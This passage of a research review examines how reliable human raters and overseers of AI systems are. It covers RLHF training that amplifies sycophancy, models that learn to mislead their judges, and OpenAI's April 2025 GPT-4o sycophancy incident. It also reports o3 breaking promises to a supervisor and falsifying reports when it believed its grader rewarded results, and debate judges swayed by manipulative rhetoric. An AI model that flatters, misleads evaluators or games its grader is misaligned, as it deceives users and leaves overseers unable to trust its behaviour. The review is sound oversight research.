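Raters also depend on the firms that employ them. Mercor's contracts forbid workers to name the customer, even to colleagues, or to describe their work except in general terms. Contractors for Uber's AI training business complained of unexplained dismissals (Bitter, 2026, *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*). Surge AI's platform often drops people without telling them, so they log in and find no tasks. A rater who thinks a guideline rewards wrong answers can complain only to a firm that may drop them for it,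 so staying silent is safer and the developer may never hear about the fault.

Firms have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. A worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, said the platform withholds the reasons for suspensions to avoid helping scammers. But honest workers need those reasons to correct mistakes.

Irving and Askell's definition of human values also calls for reflection, which these jobs rarely allow. One Mercor recruit received an offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with a training call scheduled for 45 minutes after she signed. She accepted, then scored chatbot conversations until she could no longer stay awake. Debate depends on judges who change their minds when someone points out a bias. A judge who would do so after an hour's thought may not in a five-minute task, and the developer would then train the model on the judge's first impressions.

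Developers could give better working conditions to the people whose judgments matter most. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a company that had 7 of its own annotators and 40 from an outside firm create conversations for an AI system that answers questions using documents. The in-house annotators were generally older and more experienced, and earned an hourly wage. The outside annotators received instructions through an intermediary and earned money only for conversations that passed review.

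A small in-house team could judge a few important debates slowly, ask what an instruction means, and reconsider its verdicts. It couldn't produce as many ratings as the tens of thousands of people who now do this work. Its members would also have a stake in the verdicts, because they would work for the company whose model they were judging.

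## How often are human judgments wrong when nobody is trying to mislead them?

Raters who are short of time and unsure what their guidelines mean will make mistakes, but it is hard to find out how many. Most studies of preference data measure how often raters agree with each other, and few of the questions raters are asked have a right answer to check against.

### Agreement between raters

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two public datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of answers. In MultiPref, with four raters per pair, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, with three to five raters per pair, they disagreed on 24% of about 12,000. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

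Even careless raters agree sometimes. If two people each pass 90% of answers without reading them, they will agree 82% of the time by luck. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. Zhang and colleagues used a version that gives more weight to large disagreements, and got 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

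Much of this disagreement is about taste. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and found that the length of the answers played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 disputes. Factual mistakes and other faults in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%. In one pair, the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. A rater could prefer either answer without being wrong.

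People also disagree with themselves. In the experiment behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT, so nobody else could know better which answer they preferred. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side 68% of the time. Suppose that each person has a settled preference and picks it with probability a on each occasion. The two choices then match with probability

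a² + (1 − a)²,

which is 0.68 when a is 0.8. On this simple model, people misreport their own taste one time in five. For answers they had first called "much better", the same calculation gives about 85%, whereas Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters pick an obviously better clip 95% of the time. The sample is small, however, and some participants may really have changed their minds.

Asking raters to explain their choices would not catch many of these slips. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. Some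 participants may have noticed a swap and not reported it. The swaps came after the choices, so they don't show that the choices were wrong.

Agreement rates vary widely between studies. Wu's participants matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, only 56% of the time, while raters in *TaP* (2025) agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 prompts. More time and expertise do not necessarily bring agreement. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, yet agreed only 71% of the time. These percentages are hard to compare because *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that people agree more when the systems they compare differ clearly in quality. Easy comparisons can make raters look more reliable than they are.

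High agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right, because they may be making the same mistakes. Suppose two raters agree on 71% of a set of yes-or-no questions that have right answers. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of the remaining questions, so disagreement proves that someone is making mistakes. But on the 71%, they may both be right or both be wrong, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 14.5% to 85.5%.

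### Accuracy where a right answer exists

In *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained annotators scored each answer, and all three agreed 81% of the time. The paper measured their accuracy on 210 answers that a more expert team had also scored, and they matched the experts 91% of the time on average. Both teams used the same guidelines, so the 91% may show only that they interpreted them the same way.

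Accuracy is lower on questions whose answers don't depend on a guideline. In a small study in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), 19 people were right 84% of the time in one setting and 81% in another. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true and, before any help from AI, were right 59–64% of the time, depending on the group. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people without specialist knowledge were right 55% of the time on questions about law, medicine and an invented language. Guessing would have given 50% on the last two tasks.

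Human overseers have no single error rate, because the results depend heavily on how hard the researchers made the questions. Rahman and colleagues kept only claims whose false versions sounded plausible, and Recchia and colleagues wanted questions that their participants could not answer unaided. Scalable oversight is meant for such questions, so the lower accuracy figures are more relevant.

### Agreeable, confident and long answers

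Some features of an answer win approval whether or not the answer is good. One is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and that they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that an assertive tone skewed raters' estimates of how many factual errors an answer contained.

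Later experiments support the finding on sycophancy. In two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system. Given a choice of which to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

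Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. They may have accurately reported which conversation they enjoyed, and their choice becomes an error only if a developer treats it as a judgment of the advice's quality.

People don't always prefer a more flattering AI system. The user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a baseline system with an "objective" version and two sycophantic ones. Participants rated the baseline highest on both satisfaction and trust. The objective version scored 3.76 on satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.73 on trust, against 4.26. Participants also found the objective version less respectful, so they may have disliked its manner more than its honesty.

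There is less recent evidence on confident answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which users took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A rater could make this mistake with the earlier research summary by trusting a sentence because it has a reference, without opening the reference.

People can also approve a long, mostly correct summary that contains a serious error, such as a wrong dose. A summary is faithful to its source only if every sentence is, so one false sentence in twenty should be enough to fail it. *Averaging Bias* (2026) tested whether people apply this rule by comparing their overall verdicts with sentence-by-sentence scores from five AI judges. If people were strict, their verdicts would follow the lowest sentence score. On two of four datasets, their verdicts followed the average score more closely than the lowest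 for all five judges, and on the other two they did so for three of the five. Manual checks confirmed that answers people had passed contained real errors.

### What evaluators believe before they start

An overseer usually knows something about the system, if only that it is generally good. Recchia and colleagues tested how people judge answers from an AI system they know is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four.

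After the conversation, people were right 71% of the time. This was better than they did alone, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. Half the participants first read arguments for both options. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, although they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

The second study gave people more time and better pay. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, at $17.50 per question. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research suggestions from the model, but they were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. Ten other people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%, and the best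 two beat all 106 freelancers.

After their research, the freelancers became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and someone who confirms them may feel surer of the conclusion even if none of those statements supports it. Paying the second group of freelancers a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

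The study doesn't prove that the freelancers' belief in the model caused the effect. Everyone heard the same description of the model, so nobody knows whether people with a lower opinion of it would have researched more critically. An ordinary web search might also turn up misleading evidence on these questions. Still, confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value.

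Overseers also have beliefs about the subject. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were skeptical of it. Before any AI system had argued with them, the judges who accepted the consensus were right on about 64% of the claims and the skeptics on 59–62%. Accepting the consensus helped little. For example, a judge could know that masks work in general without knowing whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks, as one claim said.

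The judges then either watched two AI systems debate the claim or talked to one system that argued for an assigned answer (called consultancy). Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. After consultancy, the mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63% to 56%, and the skeptics' rose from 59% to 64%. The system in consultancy argued for the false answer about half the time, so the consultancy scores partly measure how well people resist persuasion.

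### Approving the work of AI agents

A person who supervises an AI agent may have to approve dozens of steps in an afternoon, often while using the agent to get their own work done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reviews evidence that these supervisors develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. They also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Experienced programmers, for example, took an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

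Human overseers' judgment may get worse as AI agents improve. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling problems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this idea to AI agents, but it is a position paper without new experiments, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

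*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how human review changed at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of code changes they completed with the help of AI. Ten months later, they had nearly met this target, and AI was writing about 90% of the changes. Since early 2025, the total number of changes had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

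The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. There were now about 310 changes for every 100 before, so the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human had reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. Automated review covered 84% of changes by the end, up from 19%.

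The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, though it should have risen if reviewers had been letting more bad code through. Programmers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary. The damage may also not have shown up yet, because engineers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem and traces it to that change. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

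The reviewers don't seem to have been especially careless with AI-written code. Among changes of similar size by the same programmer in the same month, those written by AI were as likely to receive human review as the others and drew about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, the rate of human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Both results suggest that the amount of code matters more than any special trust in AI.

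### Which of these errors would cancel out?

Adding raters reduces random error but not shared bias. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on average. If each person errs independently on every question, a majority of nine will be right about 90% of the time. Now suppose that each person is right 80% of the time on 80 out of 100 questions, but only 30% of the time on the other 20 because of a shared bias. The average is still 70%, but a majority of nine will be wrong about 90% of the time on the biased questions. It will be right on about 80 of the 100 questions overall, and adding more raters will not improve that result.

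Few studies can tell these two situations apart.

| Finding | Likely kind of error | What the study can separate |
|---|---|---|
| People reverse their own choices (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | Random | Detects slips, but not a bias that a person shows both times |
| Raters disagree about a pair (Zhang and colleagues) | Often none, only taste | Separates taste from mistakes in a sample |
| Agreeable answers get higher ratings (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*) | Systematic | Shows the direction, but has no right answer to compare with |
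| Long answers pass despite a false sentence (*Averaging Bias*) | Systematic | Shows the direction and confirms real errors |
| Research raises confidence in wrong AI answers (Recchia and colleagues) | Systematic | Shows the direction, but not the cause |
| People misjudge claims about COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | Unclear | Gives accuracy by group, but not how often people made the same mistake |
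| Reviewers approve code without comment (He and colleagues) | Unclear | Has no record of which approved changes were faulty |

Recchia and colleagues' second study comes closest to separating shared bias from random error, because its questions had right answers and many people answered each one. In their statistical model, confidence in the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29, in log-odds). People therefore tended to struggle with the same questions, as they would if they shared a bias. However, the same pattern would appear if some questions were so hard that everyone had to guess, and those errors would be random.

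## Can a model learn to mislead the people who judge it?

A model trained on people's verdicts becomes more likely to produce whatever people approved, including answers they approved by mistake. Judges may therefore make more mistakes on the model's answers after training than before.

### How a judge's weakness becomes a target

Suppose a model answers hard questions and gets half of them right. Raters approve 80% of its right answers. They approve 40% of its wrong answers if it writes them plainly, but 70% if it adds invented statistics. If the model writes plainly, raters approve 60% of its answers overall. If it learns to add statistics, and these don't change how raters judge its right answers, approval rises to 75% even though it still gets only half the questions right.

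A model can learn to mislead raters without any intention to deceive, as long as some of its answers happen to contain statistics and raters approve those answers more often. It would gain even more approval by getting more questions right, because raters approve right answers more often than wrong ones that contain statistics. Misleading answers therefore help the model most when it can't find the right answer or the raters can't recognise it.

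*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which bias in preference data tilts the reward and then changes the model's behaviour. A small bias can have a large effect. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its behaviour before training. If β is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of answer 1 over answer 2 by

e^((r₁ − r₂)/β).

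Suppose raters prefer an agreeable answer to a frank one 55% of the time. Under the scoring formula for RLHF, the agreeable answer scores ln(55/45) ≈ 0.2 points higher. If β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 55. A model that gave one agreeable answer for every ten frank ones before training would then give the agreeable answer about 85% of the time.

A model can also exploit a reward model in ways that people can recognise. For example, researchers once trained a summariser on an automatic score and got summaries that scored well but were barely readable. A developer who reads a few of them will notice the problem. An exploit that also fools people is harder to notice, and it is possible because the reward model learned from human judgments and may share people's weaknesses.

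### An experiment with RLHF, and its bugs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to mislead their judges in ordinary training. They trained one small model to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They asked people to judge answers to 250 questions per task, produced before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer about a passage. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

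For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from users' comparisons of chatbots' answers on a public website. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because their evaluators also tended to write a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
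|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it compares how convincing their errors were. The evaluators made no less effort with the trained models, using the full three minutes on the passages either way and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their made-up evidence was more believable. The faulty programs were harder to read, and more of them passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

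In 2026, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged these results in an ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they repeated the training on passages, the model chose the same option about 98% of the time. They found that the code cut each passage so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

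Chandna and colleagues fixed this in the setting that used general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone may not explain the original result.

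Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly ordinary training with paid raters acts on that incentive.

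Wen and colleagues defend their set-up in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They say that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They stand by describing the deception as unintended, but concede that where to draw the line is debatable.

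Their point about time has some merit, since some contractors for Google had five minutes to check an answer's facts. But even a hurried rater can look up one claim, so a model that makes false claims will sometimes lose points for it. A reward model that can't see the passage can't penalise claims that contradict it. The experiment therefore tested an extreme case, in which the reward barely depended on truth. The verdicts in the table came from real people, so the experiment does show that people can become worse at judging a model after it trains on such a reward. But it is no longer good evidence that RLHF has this effect when the reward model can see what it needs to judge the answer.

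*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### When ChatGPT became too agreeable

Users had a similar effect on a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

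OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company also found that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

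Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

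OpenAI released the new version on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The trial with users was a poor check on a model trained partly on users' ratings. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, training makes the model more agreeable, and the model then scores better in a trial that measures whether people like it. A useful check required evaluators with a different standard, such as the expert testers. OpenAI later called its decision to overrule them "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good.

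Users may also rate an answer before they can know whether it was good. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may like being told the decision is brave, click thumbs-up, and run out of money months later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of an update that changed several things at once, and it does not measure how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. But it shows that a large developer with several kinds of tests can release a model that pleases its judges against their interests. Chandna and colleagues also accept that user feedback has caused such problems in real products, but they distinguish it from feedback by paid raters, who have guidelines and are usually not asking for advice about their own lives.

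### Does the model know what its grader wants?

A model can learn a habit that pleases its judge without any information about who the judge is. It could also learn to work out what the judge rewards and do that, which would be more dangerous because the model could adapt when the judge changes. If raters learned to distrust unsupported statistics, for instance, a model that cited them out of habit would lose approval until further training changed the habit. A model that works out what its judge rewards could switch to something else as soon as it learned of the change.

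Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this second kind of behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied OpenAI's model o3 at four stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A model that obeys its grader behaves the same as one that serves its users as long as the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers had to tell the two apart.

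They did this by training copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader liked one style of code and users liked the opposite style. In another set, the preferences were reversed. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines the model's preference for the grader as

The measure is how often the model uses a style when the grader likes it and users don't, minus how often it uses that style when users like it and the grader doesn't.

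A positive result means the model favours the grader. The comparison needs both sets of documents because a model that reads only about the grader's taste may generalise that taste to users. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

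o3's preference for the grader tended to grow during training. Its preferences in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on two other groups of tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. When the documents described leaders who wanted honesty and a grader that rewarded finished tasks, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report,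 showed a similar pattern. The late version sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader would reward.

The grader in these documents was a computer program, and Højmark and colleagues did not test whether the model would look for weaknesses in a human. They studied one training run and mostly programming tasks, and the model learned about the grader from documents that plainly described what it rewarded. A model in ordinary use would have to infer what its raters like. Still, the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A human overseer who saw it keep its promises would not know whether it would keep them under a grader that rewarded only results.

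### Debate's answer

Debate relies on a second system to expose the first, so it depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They illustrate the claim with a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat and describe it to a judge who can't see it. One player points to the cat's green eye. The other, who has to claim that the animal is a dog, says the green patch is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also be green above or below that patch. Each new lie has to fit everything the players have already said, and the dispute narrows until they disagree about a single point in the picture, which the honest player can reveal to the judge. When the researchers played the game informally, they found lying extremely difficult.

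"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which an honest debater and a liar argued before a judge about which handwritten digit an image showed. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but 74.4% when the liar could leave the choice open and exploit any mistake by the judge. So the advantage of honesty depends partly on rules that make a liar commit to one answer.

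Debate also depends on the debaters being equally strong, because a much stronger debater may tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues would use two copies of the same model for this reason. They admit that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds dangerous, but they think removing the competition would make matters worse. If both debaters were rewarded for appearing honest, they could agree on the same lie.

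*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can still judge a debate when one side uses manipulative rhetoric. The researchers had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had suspected that person. Each side spoke three times and could use only facts from the story.

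The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four weaknesses:

- anchoring, or giving too much weight to what one hears first
- a preference for longer answers
- a tendency to overlook faulty logic
- a tendency to trust technical language

Each manipulation had two versions for each side. With one unmanipulated debate per story, this gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

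The manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise split evenly, about 59% would choose that side. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The study therefore supports an overall effect but does not show which methods caused it.

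Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for persuasiveness. Six AI models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The average effect of unselected debates might be smaller. On the other hand, the researchers told the AI systems which methods to use, while a system trained against human judges could search for the methods that work best on them. The study shows that people are susceptible to these methods, but it doesn't show that training would produce them.

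Only 30% of judges correctly named the manipulated side, and only 11% the type of manipulation. Those who identified that side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Recognising manipulation may have protected judges, but people who already disbelieved a speaker may also have been quicker to call that speaker manipulative.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Since the two groups were meant to be equal in size, overall accuracy was probably close to 52%, little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

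These results are less damaging to debate than they first appear, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's as they were in the original debate. Irving and colleagues expect an opponent to notice a trick and point it out, and this opponent had no chance to do so. Other studies have found that debate helps human judges. It raised accuracy on the COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues used, and Carro and colleagues (2026) also found an improvement. None of this settles whether an opponent can protect people from a debater trained to exploit them.

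### Flaws that an opponent can't repair

Wei Dai objects that a judge may have flaws that no opponent can repair in time. He raised the objection in an online discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a proposal for keeping an AI system confined and free of wider ambitions. He compares such a flaw to a buffer overflow, a programming error that lets an attacker take control of a computer by sending it more data than it has room for. Once the computer has processed the data, a warning from another machine comes too late. If some sequence of words could affect a person similarly, the opponent's next speech would not help, because the judge could no longer weigh it.

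A debater might see its opponent's attack coming and tell the judge to stop reading. But a dishonest debater could make the same accusation against an honest one. To find out who is right, the judge would have to read the accused debater's reply, which may be the attack. If the judge refuses to read it, any debater can silence its opponent with an accusation.

One answer in the discussion was that the judge could require an explanation of the alleged manipulation instead of letting an accusation end the debate. This works if explaining a manipulation is easier than carrying it out. Wei Dai replied that this assumption rules out a large class of possible flaws in the judge, and that he could find no argument for it in the debate proposal.

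Irving and colleagues think it unlikely that a single short sentence could take control of a person's mind, so they would keep statements short and let the opposing debater reply before an attack is complete. They also suggest that developers might notice an early attack, for example if a debater began to win every time it spoke first. They concede that noticing an attack would not help if the first successful one also freed the system from human control.

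Short statements are a reasonable defence against attacks that build up slowly, such as a misleading story, because the opponent can interrupt. They protect less well if each statement is harmless alone and the judge changes his mind before the opponent sees the pattern. Experiments can measure how well opponents counter known tricks, but they can't rule out a flaw that nobody has found. A system much better than people at persuasion would be more likely to find one.

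## What does a model learn when the theory of its raters is wrong?

Raters' choices don't include their reasons, so developers need a theory of how raters choose before they can turn thousands of choices into a reward. If that theory is wrong, a model can learn the wrong goal even from raters who are honestly doing their best.

### The standard model

The usual theory is the scoring formula for RLHF, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. A shorter way to write it is

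P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here r is the reward, and the logistic function σ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. The probability depends only on this difference, so it stays the same if every answer's reward rises by ten points.

The model of raters assumes that they all share one reward, that they see everything that matters about the outcome, and that how often they make mistakes depends only on the difference in reward between the two answers. If two legal answers differ in reward by as much as two poems do, raters should pick the worse legal answer as often as the worse poem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls the assumption that raters follow this model "(unconsciously) widely used".

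Some of the theory's predictions are easy to test. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, it predicts that about 69% will prefer A to C, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). Real people may prefer C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons, and that no set of scores can fit them.

Random errors by raters do little harm to what the model learns. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer the correct answer to a wrong one, but one rater in ten clicks at random. The correct answer then wins 77% of the time and still earns the higher reward, though its lead falls from 1.39 points to 1.21.

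### A worked example

Now suppose that one answer is correct but hesitant and the other is wrong but confident, and that 60% of raters choose the confident one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this kind of choice. The reward model then scores the wrong answer higher by

ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41 points.

If the penalty for departing from the model's starting behaviour has a strength of 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by

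e^(ln(1.5)/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58.

A model that gave the wrong answer 5% of the time before training would give it about 75% of the time afterwards. A reward model also scores answers that nobody has compared, so it may reward a confident tone on other questions.

Skipping the reward model doesn't help. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on raters' choices, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that it uses the same formula, in which the reward gap equals the penalty strength times the change in log-odds. In this example, DPO would also train the model towards a 58-fold increase.

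### Did the raters make a mistake?

The 60% could mean that the confident tone fooled the raters, as most people would say, or that the raters cared more about tone than accuracy and chose exactly what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle such questions.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the person's goals into actions and includes all their biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

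Scientists often choose among explanations that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By that measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit, or that they are perfectly rational and want exactly what they do at every moment. Reversing both the planner and the reward also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. For example, someone who loses at chess could be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose.

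The observer in these proofs already knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation, so more data would not help. The results about simplicity depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition here. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

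People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they did not learn from observation. Asking raters what they want doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because the developer must still assume that the replies are sincere and well informed.

The standard model also makes a normative assumption, that raters want whatever they choose most often. A developer can make a better one, for instance that people who rate medical answers want the correct dose. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that the developer has to defend the assumption on other grounds, because the raters' choices can't confirm it.

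### Raters who see only part of the outcome

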